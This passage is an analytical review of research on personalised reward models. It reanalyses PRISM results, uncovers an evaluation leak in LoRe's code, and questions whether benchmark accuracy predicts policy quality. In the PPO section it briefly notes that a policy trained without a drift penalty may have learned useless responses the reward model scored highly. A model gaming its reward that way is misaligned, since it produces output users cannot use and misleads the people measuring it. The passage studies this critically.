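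The team held out whole prompts for testing. On one split, a single shared reward predicted users' choices correctly 52% of the time, while each user's own reward did so 91% of the time. Averaged over four runs, a user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

The results for synthetic users also confirm the previous section's argument about opposite tastes. LoRe was right only 51% of the time with one feature, because its weights can't be negative. With two features, it was right 88.8% of the time, about the same as Reward Basis Decomposition with one.

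The second control used PRISM's actual responses. The team picked a direction in the 4,096 numbers, removed any existing preference along it, and gave two groups of users opposite preferences along it. With 15 pairs per user, users' own rewards then predicted 88% of choices, and a shared reward predicted 57%. Without the added preferences, users' own rewards predicted 54% and the shared reward 57%.

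The method can find personal tastes in small amounts of data, but the tastes in this test were extreme, and a real person's slight liking for brevity is far harder to detect. Even the weaker of the planted signals was half as large as the whole difference between two typical responses. If that difference were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the part along any one of them would be 1/64 of the total, so the signal was 32 times the usual size. The synthetic users were also easier to model because they never contradicted themselves, and the team rejected users who were too alike and dropped pairs on which a user had no clear preference.

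### How far the null result goes

Personal weights added essentially nothing for these users and this kind of model. Even an improvement of half a percentage point would have been more than twice the spread between runs. A benefit should also have been easier to find in Community Alignment, because its creators designed the responses to differ in the values they express. The result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that the best personal information improved predictions in PRISM by 0.13 percentage points.

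This result doesn't show that people want the same things, because every reward in the experiment was a weighted sum of numbers from one existing model. That model had learned from pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues had no success personalising features of that kind. The synthetic users' tastes for formatting and other qualities could be recovered from the same numbers, which partly addresses this concern, but those tastes were weighted sums by construction. A person who wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions may not fit that form, and people's weights in PRISM shifted from one conversation to another.

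Inconsistent choices also limit how accurate any model can be. Nobody knows that limit for Community Alignment, so some of the 33% of pairs that the model gets wrong may be unpredictable. Eldagla and colleagues say that their controls "do not rule out weaker or differently encoded individual preferences", which seems right.

### The fault in LoRe's evaluation

Optimism about PRISM came partly from LoRe, for which Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy both for users in the training data and for new users, compared with 62.5% overall for a pooled model.

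When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released with LoRe, they got about 98% accuracy. This is too high to be credible, since people don't repeat their own choices that reliably. The code had stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected ones reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could use the brackets alone to tell which response was rejected. The test pairs had the same flaw, so testing on held-out pairs didn't reveal the problem.

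With both responses in the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf model. The team also discarded 151 of the 12,999 turns because they had no rejected response, only an empty pair of brackets that the code had put in its place. They corrected the reference reward, which the code had taken from an internal layer of the off-the-shelf model instead of the layer that produces the score.

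Scoring each user's held-out choices with another user's reward model would have exposed the formatting fault. The brackets reveal the answer regardless of which reward model is used, so the other user's model would have predicted the choices as well as the user's own.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team indicated in private correspondence that the fault had affected the published figures. It is unclear how. A pooled model can learn to spot brackets just as easily, yet the published one scored only 62.5%, so the published run must have differed from the released code.

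LoRe's advantage on PRISM disappeared in both later comparisons that included it. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which selected PRISM users by the same rule as the original evaluation, reports 63.0% for LoRe and 64.4% for a pooled model. Lee and colleagues got 60.0% and 60.1%, respectively. It is unknown whether either team reused the faulty preprocessing, but their low scores make it unlikely that the fault was still fully present, because it should have pushed every trained model's score towards 98%.

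### Why PRISM accuracies from different studies can't be compared

LoRe's 71.0% and the 61.8% that Lee and colleagues reported for their own method don't show which method is better, because even pooled models, which use no information about the user, score very differently from study to study. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating a reward model's scores for individual raters, adds another example.

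| Study | PRISM users | What makes the test different | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Not comparable with the others | Fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters | 60.1% |
| Bose and colleagues | 1,286 | Users with at least six conversations, half of each user's data held out | 62.5% |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 1,029 | 15,754 held-out pairs, with no minimum per user | 63.3% |
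| *PEBS* | 1,391 | Whole users held out, 7-billion-parameter model | 64.0% |
| Ryan and colleagues | 723 | Only pairs on which several AI judges disagreed, 8-billion-parameter model | 64.3% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 1,287 | Accuracy averaged over users, not pairs | 64.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,309 | Opening turns only, linear model of a dozen text features | 65.8% |

The simplest reward model has the highest figure. Chen and colleagues tested only opening turns, where the responses usually come from different language models and differ clearly in quality. Replies in later turns are more similar, so a test that includes them is harder for any reward model.

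Filtering the test pairs can raise or lower accuracy. Ryan and colleagues dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than a tenth of the scale, which makes a test easier, and kept the pairs that AI judges disagreed on, which makes it harder. The size of the underlying model also matters. In *PEBS*, the 7-billion-parameter model beat a similar one with half a billion parameters by about 3 points.

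These differences are larger than nearly all the gains from personalisation, so the only safe comparison is between a personalised and a pooled model on the same split, trained from the same starting point. A shared benchmark such as the one Ryan and colleagues created is therefore useful, even if its filters are debatable.

### Evidence that personalisation helps

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets and found that the methods' performance differed most, by up to 36%, when users strongly disagreed with one another. The best method learned a vector for each user together with a shared reward model, and it beat separate models for each user by up to 6%.

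| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 100% | 98% |
| Personal-LLM | 8, simulated | 87% | 16% |
| TL;DR | 5, human | 49% | 27% |

Gains were largest on P-SOUPS, whose simulated users were designed to have opposite preferences. On TL;DR, the only human data, all the methods did about equally well except one that looked up a user's similar past choices, which did worse. These results are good evidence that the methods can learn personal tastes when those tastes exist and data are plentiful, but much weaker evidence about ordinary users.

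Averages can also hide the users who benefit most. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A separate model captured this user's preferences, the pooled model did not, and the method with the best average performance captured them only partly. PRISM may include real users with similarly unusual preferences, but showing this would take many comparisons from each of them.

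Dong and colleagues also found that fitting a reward model to individual simulated users reduced its accuracy on a general test of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. On TL;DR, where there was little to personalise, the drop was negligible.

PersonalRewardBench, from Ryan and colleagues, tests reward models on the choices of 131 real users from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM, each with at least five comparisons. The team kept the prompts that GPT-4o mini rated as leaving the most room for personal preference. The benchmark reserves half of the users for testing.

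Adding a user's past choices to the prompt made AI judges more accurate. On Chatbot Arena, a large judge's accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra comparison, from 2 up to 15. Personalised prompts also helped judges from other model families in 12 of 14 tests, but of the six gains measured with repeated trials, only three were statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 57.8% on PRISM but fell on Chatbot Arena.

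A user's past choices can improve a judge's predictions even without information specific to that user, because ten examples of one user's preferences also reflect what people in the dataset generally prefer. Giving the judge a different user's examples would control for this. Ryan and colleagues compared personas with random users' written wishes, but this tests what the personas describe, not whether they improve predictions for the right person.

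Among trained reward models with 8 billion parameters, the pooled model reached 64.3% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 58.2% for variational preference learning and 54.2% for PAL. But the pooled model didn't need a history for each user, so it could train on the full, unfiltered data, and its lead may partly reflect that extra data. A developer would have the same extra data, so the result is still a reason to start with a pooled model, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much personal information helps.

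A few methods slightly outperform a pooled model on PRISM. The method in *One Adapts to Any* learns a good starting point for everyone's weights, then adjusts those weights slightly for each user. Over 20 random splits it reached 65.3%, against 64.4% for the pooled model. But that version used a newer underlying reward model than most of the methods it was compared with. With the older reward model it reached 64.9%, a gain of about half a point.

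Lee and colleagues reported a 1.7-point gain over a pooled model, but much of it depended on their training loss, which allows for uncertainty. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, their method scored 58.2%, below the pooled model's 60.1%. Some of the gain may therefore come from using a loss that is less sensitive to noisy choices, rather than from information about the user. A control that substitutes another user's data would help to settle this.

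Personalisation looks slightly more effective on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. Each new annotator in these tests supplied 50 preference comparisons, and LoRe beat pooled models by about 0.5 points in one later comparison and by 0.8 to 1.8 points in the other. Having more data per person may explain the better results, although summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task.

### Ranking language models for one user

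A different kind of evidence seems to show enormous differences between people. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) examines which language models each person prefers, rather than which responses. The team ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes, then compared these rankings with the one based on everybody's votes.

Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models in two ways. They fitted a Bradley-Terry strength to each model, and they also computed Elo ratings, in which every model starts with the same rating and each vote moves points from the loser to the winner. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry and 0.43 with Elo. They conclude that overall rankings fail most users.

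Twenty-five votes are very few for ranking 20 models. Users entered 59 different prompts on average. Each vote compares two models, so a user with 59 votes has judged each model about six times, and a user with 25 votes only two or three times. Even if all users had identical tastes, their rankings would differ by chance.

A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that all users share the same tastes, and that the models' true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 13 points. A win rate estimated from six votes has a standard error of about 20 points. The expected correlation between one user's win rates and the true ones is then

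0.13 / √(0.13² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.54.

For a user with 25 votes, the expected correlation would be about 0.38. The observed Elo correlation of 0.43 lies between the two expected values, so it could arise even if users did not differ from one another. This depends on how far apart the models really are. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the expected correlations would be about 0.70 and 0.53, and 0.43 would point to real differences between users.

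Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero, which is the wrong comparison for this purpose. It would be better to simulate each user's votes from the overall ranking, using the same pairs of models, and see how low the correlations fall. It would also help to split each user's votes in half and compare the rankings from the two halves, which would show how consistent the user's ranking is.

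The 0.04 is harder to explain. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, and that Elo smooths users' ratings towards the overall ranking. But each user's Elo ratings come only from that user's votes, so other people's votes can't influence them. If a user's votes really bore no relation to the overall ranking, the Elo ratings should have shown no relation either. Bradley-Terry is known to be unreliable with so little data, because a model that has won all its votes gets an infinite strength. With three votes per model, a quarter of evenly matched models would win or lose all of them. This may not account for the whole gap, but a problem with the estimates seems more likely than a difference in taste that only one method detects.

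The team also tried to predict each user's ratings of the models from the topics and style of their prompts. Compared with predicting the average rating for every user, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley-Terry ratings. If this held up, it would be evidence that users differ, but the test covered only 18 people, and the team had chosen its networks by their error on the same 18. Even a sound result might reflect what people ask about more than what they like, since someone who mostly asks for code will favour models that are good at code.

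## Testing reward models against a user's written criteria

In the previous section's tests, a reward model was right when it agreed with a choice the user had made. Another kind of test uses written criteria for a good answer and doesn't ask the user to judge any responses. Researchers produce one response that meets the criteria and one that doesn't, and the reward model is right if it scores the first one higher.

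Testing against written criteria avoids the noise in people's choices, but it assumes that the user would prefer the response that meets their criteria. The PRISM results give some reason to doubt this. A method can therefore do well when tested against users' criteria but not against their choices, or the reverse, even when a paper such as *P-GenRM* reports both tests.

### Criteria from StackExchange posts

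*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) takes its criteria from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where each post has a title and a longer description. The title serves as the question, and the user's earlier posts serve as a profile. A language model read the description and listed the points an answer should cover, about five per question in the test set. Two annotators checked the lists for 100 questions and rated their match with the descriptions at 4.9 out of 5 on average.

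Salemi and Zamani preferred using written criteria to asking people to pick a response, because someone who sees only a few responses may never see the one they would like best. But these criteria describe what a user wants for one question, not their lasting preferences. The same person might want a comparison of methods in one post and reassurance in the next. A chatbot user could also type the criteria into the prompt, so no model would have to guess them.

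Stack Exchange lets askers mark an answer as accepted. Researchers could use this to check whether they tend to accept the answers that meet more of their criteria, which would connect the two kinds of test.

### How Personalized RewardBench builds its pairs

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,830 LaMP-QA questions, each from a different user, into a test for reward models. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers of up to 100 words. Both prompts included the question and ten relevant earlier posts retrieved from the same user. The prompt for the chosen answer also listed the user's criteria as points the user expected, while the prompt for the rejected answer listed them as points to avoid.

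Five annotators then rated the responses from 1 to 5 on general quality and on the user's criteria. If they found a response unsatisfactory, the team had it rewritten using their comments. This affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second.

| Average rating, chosen / rejected | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.99 / 4.72 |
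| Relevance | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.98 / 4.50 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.97 / 4.30 |
| The user's criteria | 4.84 / 1.46 | 4.88 / 1.44 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

In Ma and colleagues' own ratings, the rejected responses scored lower than the chosen ones on every general quality in every domain, which contradicts their claim that the two responses "differ exclusively in personal alignment". These gaps are much smaller than the gap on the user's criteria, but a reward model may need only a small difference in quality to pick the right response.

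One of the questions is "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?", and the criteria include communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer suggests changing the focus of the research but never addresses whether to tell the supervisor. Most people would prefer the chosen answer without knowing anything about the student. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the overlap with general good advice. They used this example because it was the first in its domain, not because it was extreme.

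### What the best score measures

Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best score on the benchmark, 75.94%, in the lifestyle domain. It scored 72.36% on arts and 75.51% on society. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personalisation.

By default, the reward models saw only the question and the two responses, not the user's earlier posts or criteria, so their scores can't show a failure to use that information. The score shows how often the response that meets a user's criteria also matches general taste. If the criteria were purely personal, a reward model with no information about the user would score about 50%. A score near 76% suggests that much of what these users wanted is what most people would want. A better general reward model could raise the score further without becoming any more personalised.

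Some of the score could also come from style. A simple classifier that saw only how often a response used 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", told chosen from rejected responses 61–65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that there is no stylistic shortcut, but it is well above chance and close to what several reward models achieved. The reward models probably relied mostly on content, though. When the team had every response reworded, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. (Their accuracy on the original wording in this check differs from the main results by up to 6.5 points, so the check isn't entirely reassuring.)

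When Gemini 3 Flash received the true criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. A language model can evidently apply a written list of requirements. But this test was easy because the same model had written the responses from those criteria, and the response that better met them was usually also better in general.

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 language models explicit criteria and asked them to judge pairs of responses. The models were consistently less accurate when the criteria favoured the less popular response. Users with unusual preferences may therefore benefit less from stating them.

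### Adding the user's earlier posts

Ma and colleagues also tested reward models that were given the user's earlier posts. Adding the posts to the input made off-the-shelf models less accurate. These models had learned to score a response to a prompt, and old posts about other questions probably interfered with that.

The team had more success with a planner, a language model trained to predict the criteria from the question and the user's earlier posts. When the reward models received these predictions, their accuracy recovered and often exceeded their accuracy without any user information. But the planner may have learned what people generally want from a question rather than what the particular user wants. For example, a question about how to tell a supervisor something calls for advice on communication, whoever asks it. To find out how much the user's history contributed, the team could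 have trained a planner on questions alone or given the planner another user's posts.

Five kinds of reward model were then fine-tuned on data from Chatbot Arena. Adding a user profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and domain with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model without a profile was the most accurate in every domain, at 69–71%. However, an appendix describes that version as still receiving some context about the user, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the profile.

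The benchmark also has only one question per user and no record of past choices, which methods such as variational preference learning and PAL normally learn from. The team had to adapt these methods, so PAL's near-chance accuracy of 49–51% without profiles is weak evidence of how well it works under normal conditions.

There is better evidence that a user's history contains relevant information. Salemi and Zamani had language models write answers and scored them against the criteria. Using the asker's own posts raised scores by up to 39% over using no posts, and by up to 62% over using another user's posts. Part of the second gain may be due to irrelevant posts lowering the scores, since another user's history seems to have been worse than none.

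### Best-of-N and PPO results

A benchmark is more useful if the reward models that do well on it also lead to better responses. Ma and colleagues checked this for six reward models using two procedures.

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change. Ma and colleagues set N to 16.

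Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF. It changes the policy to make responses that scored better than expected more likely, and limits how far the policy can move in each update. The team removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The policy was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. A larger Qwen model scored its responses against each user's criteria. The untrained policy's average score was 0.136.

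| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy, mean of three domains | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The least accurate reward model on the benchmark came second under both procedures. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Ranking the six models at random would give a correlation at least as high as the best-of-N figure about a third of the time, and at least as high as the PPO figure about a quarter of the time.

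Ma and colleagues nevertheless call the benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. They emphasise another measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, which was 0.92 for best-of-N and 0.93 for PPO. This measure gives most weight to the top of the ranking. Because InternLM2 7B came first every time, the measure couldn't have fallen below about 0.90, even with the other five models in reverse order. The team also gives narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these don't reflect the main uncertainty, which comes from having only six models.

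PersonalRewardBench, the choice-based benchmark from Ryan and colleagues, had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. With six models, that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours the new benchmark, because the judge scored the policy's responses against the same criteria that defined the new benchmark's correct answers. PersonalRewardBench tests agreement with other people's choices on other questions.

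The PPO results were also erratic. Training with InternLM2 20B as the reward model lowered the policy's scores in two domains from 0.12 and 0.14 to below 0.01, even though InternLM2 20B had ranked 63–67% of the pairs in those domains correctly. Training included no penalty for drifting from the original model, so the policy may have learned to produce useless responses that the reward model scored highly.

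### Simulated users made from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, defined each user's preferences with a formula instead of written criteria. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from strong language models of the time, and scored every response with ten existing reward models. A simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores:

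R_u(x, y) = w_u1 RM_1(x, y) + … + w_u10 RM_10(x, y).

Each user's weights on the reward models are random, never negative, and add up to one. A single setting controls how evenly the weights are spread, ranging from each user almost copying one reward model to all users having nearly the same average taste.

The resulting users disagree a lot, with one response winning a majority of their votes on only about half of the prompts. When the team instead gave a reward model descriptions of different people and had it score responses for each, one response won a majority on close to 90% of prompts.

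This design's main advantage is that the formula can score any response for any user, including new responses. Researchers can create thousands of users and measure how many choices a method needs to learn their preferences. They can also detect gains that have nothing to do with the user. In one experiment, a small chatbot's responses scored higher after it saw the user's favourite responses to similar prompts. They also scored higher when it saw the user's least favourite responses labelled as favourites. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the examples helped partly because stronger models had written them.

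PersonalLLM can't show how much real people would gain from personalisation. Its simulated users never contradict themselves, and they can differ only where its ten reward models differ. The formula for their preferences also has exactly the form that LoRe assumes, which gives LoRe and similar methods an advantage they may not have with real people.

Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users' answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions of answers, the users scored 0.839. This score isn't very informative, because OpenAI's small, old ada model scored only slightly lower for most demographic groups. A simulated population can also match the overall distribution without any of its members resembling a real person. The team presents its users as a way to test methods and doesn't claim that they are realistic.

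### Real statements tested on real choices

The most direct test would give a reward model a real user's written preferences and measure how well it predicts the same user's choices. It would then repeat the test with no written preferences and with another user's, to compare the results. Few experiments come close to this design.

Chen and colleagues tried a simple version with PRISM, adding to their pooled model a measure of how similar each response was to the participant's written wishes. Accuracy rose by 0.06 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.13. But text similarity is a poor way to use a request, because a wish for "no lectures about safety" may be most similar to a response that lectures about safety. Using a language model to judge whether each response meets the wish might work better.

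*PEARL* (2026) gives a model PRISM participants' eight stated preferences, as numbers rather than written statements, and tests it on their ratings of responses. The model also receives 32 learned numbers, so its overall performance doesn't show how much the stated preferences add. Chung and colleagues also used survey answers in LiteraryTaste, rather than statements in the readers' own words.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) came closer to testing a reward model against a user's written criteria, although its participants judged behaviour instead of chatbot responses. In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent collecting apples on a small grid was acting respectfully. In the second, nine people chose what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. Participants first explained their views on a few examples to GPT-3.5,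 which suggested what they might be paying attention to and asked them to respond. A language model then read each conversation and predicted how that person would label new cases.

| Predictor | Respectful behaviour | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
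| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%. The conversation was more useful than 30 labels for respectful behaviour, which people disagreed about more. The pooled network did better than the conversation on the driving dilemmas, which people agreed about more.

These results are encouraging for written statements, but they don't isolate the effect of a person's own words. Blair and colleagues didn't test the language model without a statement or with another person's statement. The conversation also changed how some participants defined respect. Participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, which may have made their labels easier to predict from what they had just said.

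Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment compared predictions made with and without a person's statement. It is the clearest evidence that people's own words can help predict their choices, but it did not test choices between language model responses.

Some similar tests use people's real statements but choices simulated by a language model. Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated PRISM judgements for which a language model had also rewritten one response in each pair to suit a randomly chosen participant. Such tests measure whether a method can recover a language model's interpretation of a person's statement, not whether it can predict what the person would have chosen. *Drift* (2025) similarly notes that participants' PRISM profiles may not match the preferences behind their ratings.

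Many statements are also hard to apply. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a PRISM participant whose description begins "I believe it's important for people in a group to work together". That description would do little to help a reward model choose between two answers about a visa application. PRISM already contains written wishes and choices from the same people, so researchers could run the direct test without collecting new data. They would give a capable language model each participant's own wishes, a stranger's wishes or none, and compare how well it predicts the participant's choices in each case.

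## Whether higher reward accuracy changes what the model writes

Users see the text that a policy writes, not the reward model's scores, so a more accurate reward model helps them only if it improves that text. Held-out pairwise accuracy doesn't test this directly, because it measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses.

### Three ways to apply a reward

Developers can use a reward to train the policy, to choose among several finished responses (best-of-N sampling), or to steer a response as the policy writes it. Training a separate policy for each user is expensive, so the other two methods are attractive for personalisation.

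Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model orders the responses, while training also depends on how far apart their scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, even if it orders them perfectly. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. The same reward model can also give widely spread scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's, and accuracy computed without the policy doesn't measure this difference.

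### One step of reward-guided decoding

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, introduced a widely used rule for steering a response. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the method takes the policy's most probable next tokens and gives each candidate v the score

score(v) = ln π(v | x, y) + w × r(x, y + v),

where x is the prompt, y is the text so far and w is the weight on the reward. The simplest version adds the token with the highest score and repeats the process.

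Suppose a user who likes sympathetic replies writes, "I failed my driving test. What now?" The policy has three candidates for its first token:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Reward | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.2 | −0.31 | 0.09 |
| Sorry | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.5 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| Book | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.1 | −2.20 | −2.00 |

The reward model correctly ranks "Sorry" first. But with a weight of 1, the policy still writes "You", as it would without any reward. The policy writes "Sorry" only if the weight is above 2.3, which is the gap in log-probability (0.69) divided by the gap in reward (0.3). Tripling every reward would also make it write "Sorry", without changing the reward model's accuracy.

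Khanov and colleagues used a weight of 1.5 for their main model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses their method as a baseline, set the weight to 0.5 or 1. Khanov and colleagues found that large weights made responses less coherent, and that beyond some point even the average reward fell.

### Scores for unfinished responses

The rewards in this example are for responses one token long, but reward models usually learn only from finished responses. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that such training does not constrain the scores of unfinished responses. In the extreme case, a reward model could score every finished response correctly, and so order all pairs of them correctly, but give every unfinished response a zero. Guided decoding could then change only the last token.

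Real reward models probably don't behave this badly, since unfinished responses resemble finished ones. Still, researchers have proposed training reward models to score unfinished responses. Rashid and colleagues train on the openings of responses and treat the opening of a preferred response as preferred, so an opening's score reflects how likely it is to lead to a response that people prefer. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores an opening by its best possible continuation. An opening that usually leads to a dull answer but could lead to an excellent one would score low on the first approach and high on the second.

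### Policy accuracy

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether accurate personalised reward models are also good at guiding a policy. They used LoRe, PReF, variational preference learning (VPL) and other methods to train reward models based on language models with at most half a billion parameters. They then used these reward models to guide policies with up to 7 billion parameters.

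Their first measure, policy accuracy, is the share of held-out pairs in which the decoding rule gives the user's chosen response a higher total score than the rejected one. The total for a response y is

S(y) = Σ_t [ln π(y_t | x, y_<t) + w × r(x, y_≤t)],

where y_t is the token at position t. This tests the policy and the reward together, and it uses the reward for every unfinished version of the response.

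On the TL;DR summaries, reward accuracy predicted policy accuracy poorly. A method with a small separate network for each user had a reward accuracy of 76.8% but a policy accuracy of only 50–55%. The unguided policies, which ranked responses by their average log-probability per token, scored 62–65%. LoRe had a reward accuracy of 82.6% and a policy accuracy of 81%. Across methods, Kendall's tau between the two measures ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the policy, which means that the method with the higher reward accuracy also had the higher policy accuracy in 54% to 66% of comparisons.

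These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only eight methods. If the two scores were unrelated, tau across eight methods would still fall between about −0.57 and 0.57 95% of the time. The results show that reward accuracy can be badly misleading for particular methods, but they can't rule out a moderate relationship overall.

Policy accuracy is also a flawed measure of what a policy would write. Adding the same constant to every token's reward never changes which token is selected, because all the candidates at a step gain equally. But it adds more to the total for a long response than for a short one, since the formula sums over tokens. Two reward models could therefore produce the same text but have different policy accuracies. Bradley-Terry training leaves this constant undetermined, so some of the differences between methods may be meaningless.

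### Results on PRISM

On PRISM, every personalised reward model was less accurate than the pooled one. The pooled model's headline accuracy of 77.94% was measured on one test pair for each of 139 users. Rezk and colleagues tested so few pairs because measuring policy accuracy takes a lot of computation, but an appendix gives reward accuracy on the full test set.

| Reward model | Reward accuracy, one pair per user | Reward accuracy, full test set | Policy accuracy, 7-billion-parameter policy |
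|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 77.9% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% | Not applicable |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% | 63.8% |
| LoRe, alternating training | 67.2% | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| Small network per user | 52.8% | 49.7% | 58.0% |

The 64.5% figure is the better one to use because it is in line with the accuracy of pooled models in other PRISM studies. Using it reduces the pooled model's lead over the best personalised method from 3.6 points to 1.8 but doesn't change the order of the top methods.

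VPL's policy accuracy was higher than the pooled model's with the two smaller policies and slightly lower with the two larger ones. With 139 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so these reversals could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also puts some methods at a disadvantage. Rezk and colleagues trained LoRe without the existing reward model it normally starts from, and PReF without the overlapping judgements it relies on. The results show how these methods perform with small models and real, sparse data, but are weaker evidence of how well they could perform in better conditions.

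### Writing titles for a particular researcher

Ranking responses correctly, even with the decoding rule, doesn't guarantee good writing. To test this directly, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a model reads a research paper's abstract and writes a title. The target is the title the researcher used. The main measure, ROUGE-1, scores how many words the two titles share on a scale from 0 to 100.

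The dataset also contains preference pairs for training reward models. The chosen title is the paper's own, and the rejected one belongs to another paper with a similar abstract. These are the results with a 7-billion-parameter policy:

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance or examples | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| Pooled reward, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
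| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 66.5% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 |
| Random examples from the user in the prompt | – | 74.7% | 47.4 |
| Similar examples from the user in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

The pooled reward model was almost 20 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles written with each were equally close to the researchers' own. PReF's reward model was barely better than chance, and the titles written with it were nearly as good. The reward model with the highest policy accuracy led to some of the worst titles. VPL and the second version of LoRe also had low average scores, but their scores varied so much between runs that one failed run could explain each average.

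Guidance may have hardly changed the titles, in which case a more accurate reward model had little chance to improve them. This would explain the results more simply than Rezk and colleagues' conclusion that ranking and writing are completely decoupled. The ROUGE-1 scores for LoRe and the pooled model differed by at most 0.03 points at each of four policy sizes, which suggests that they led to nearly the same text. The team chose the reward weight partly for its effect on ROUGE-1 and fluency, which would have favoured a low weight if strong guidance damaged the titles.

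The experiment does show the danger of evaluating text with the same reward model that guided it. The pooled model scored its guided titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point. Khanov and colleagues had measured much of their success this way, reporting a 19.6% rise in average reward. They also had GPT-4 compare responses, and it rated the guided ones better or equal in 64.3% of cases.

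### Examples in the prompt

The best results came from putting eight of the researcher's earlier examples in the prompt and using no reward model. With examples chosen for their similarity to the new abstract, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 48.9, about 3 points more than with the best reward model. The advantage was 1.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter policy. Smaller policies did worse with examples than with the best reward models, and the smallest did slightly worse with examples than with neither.

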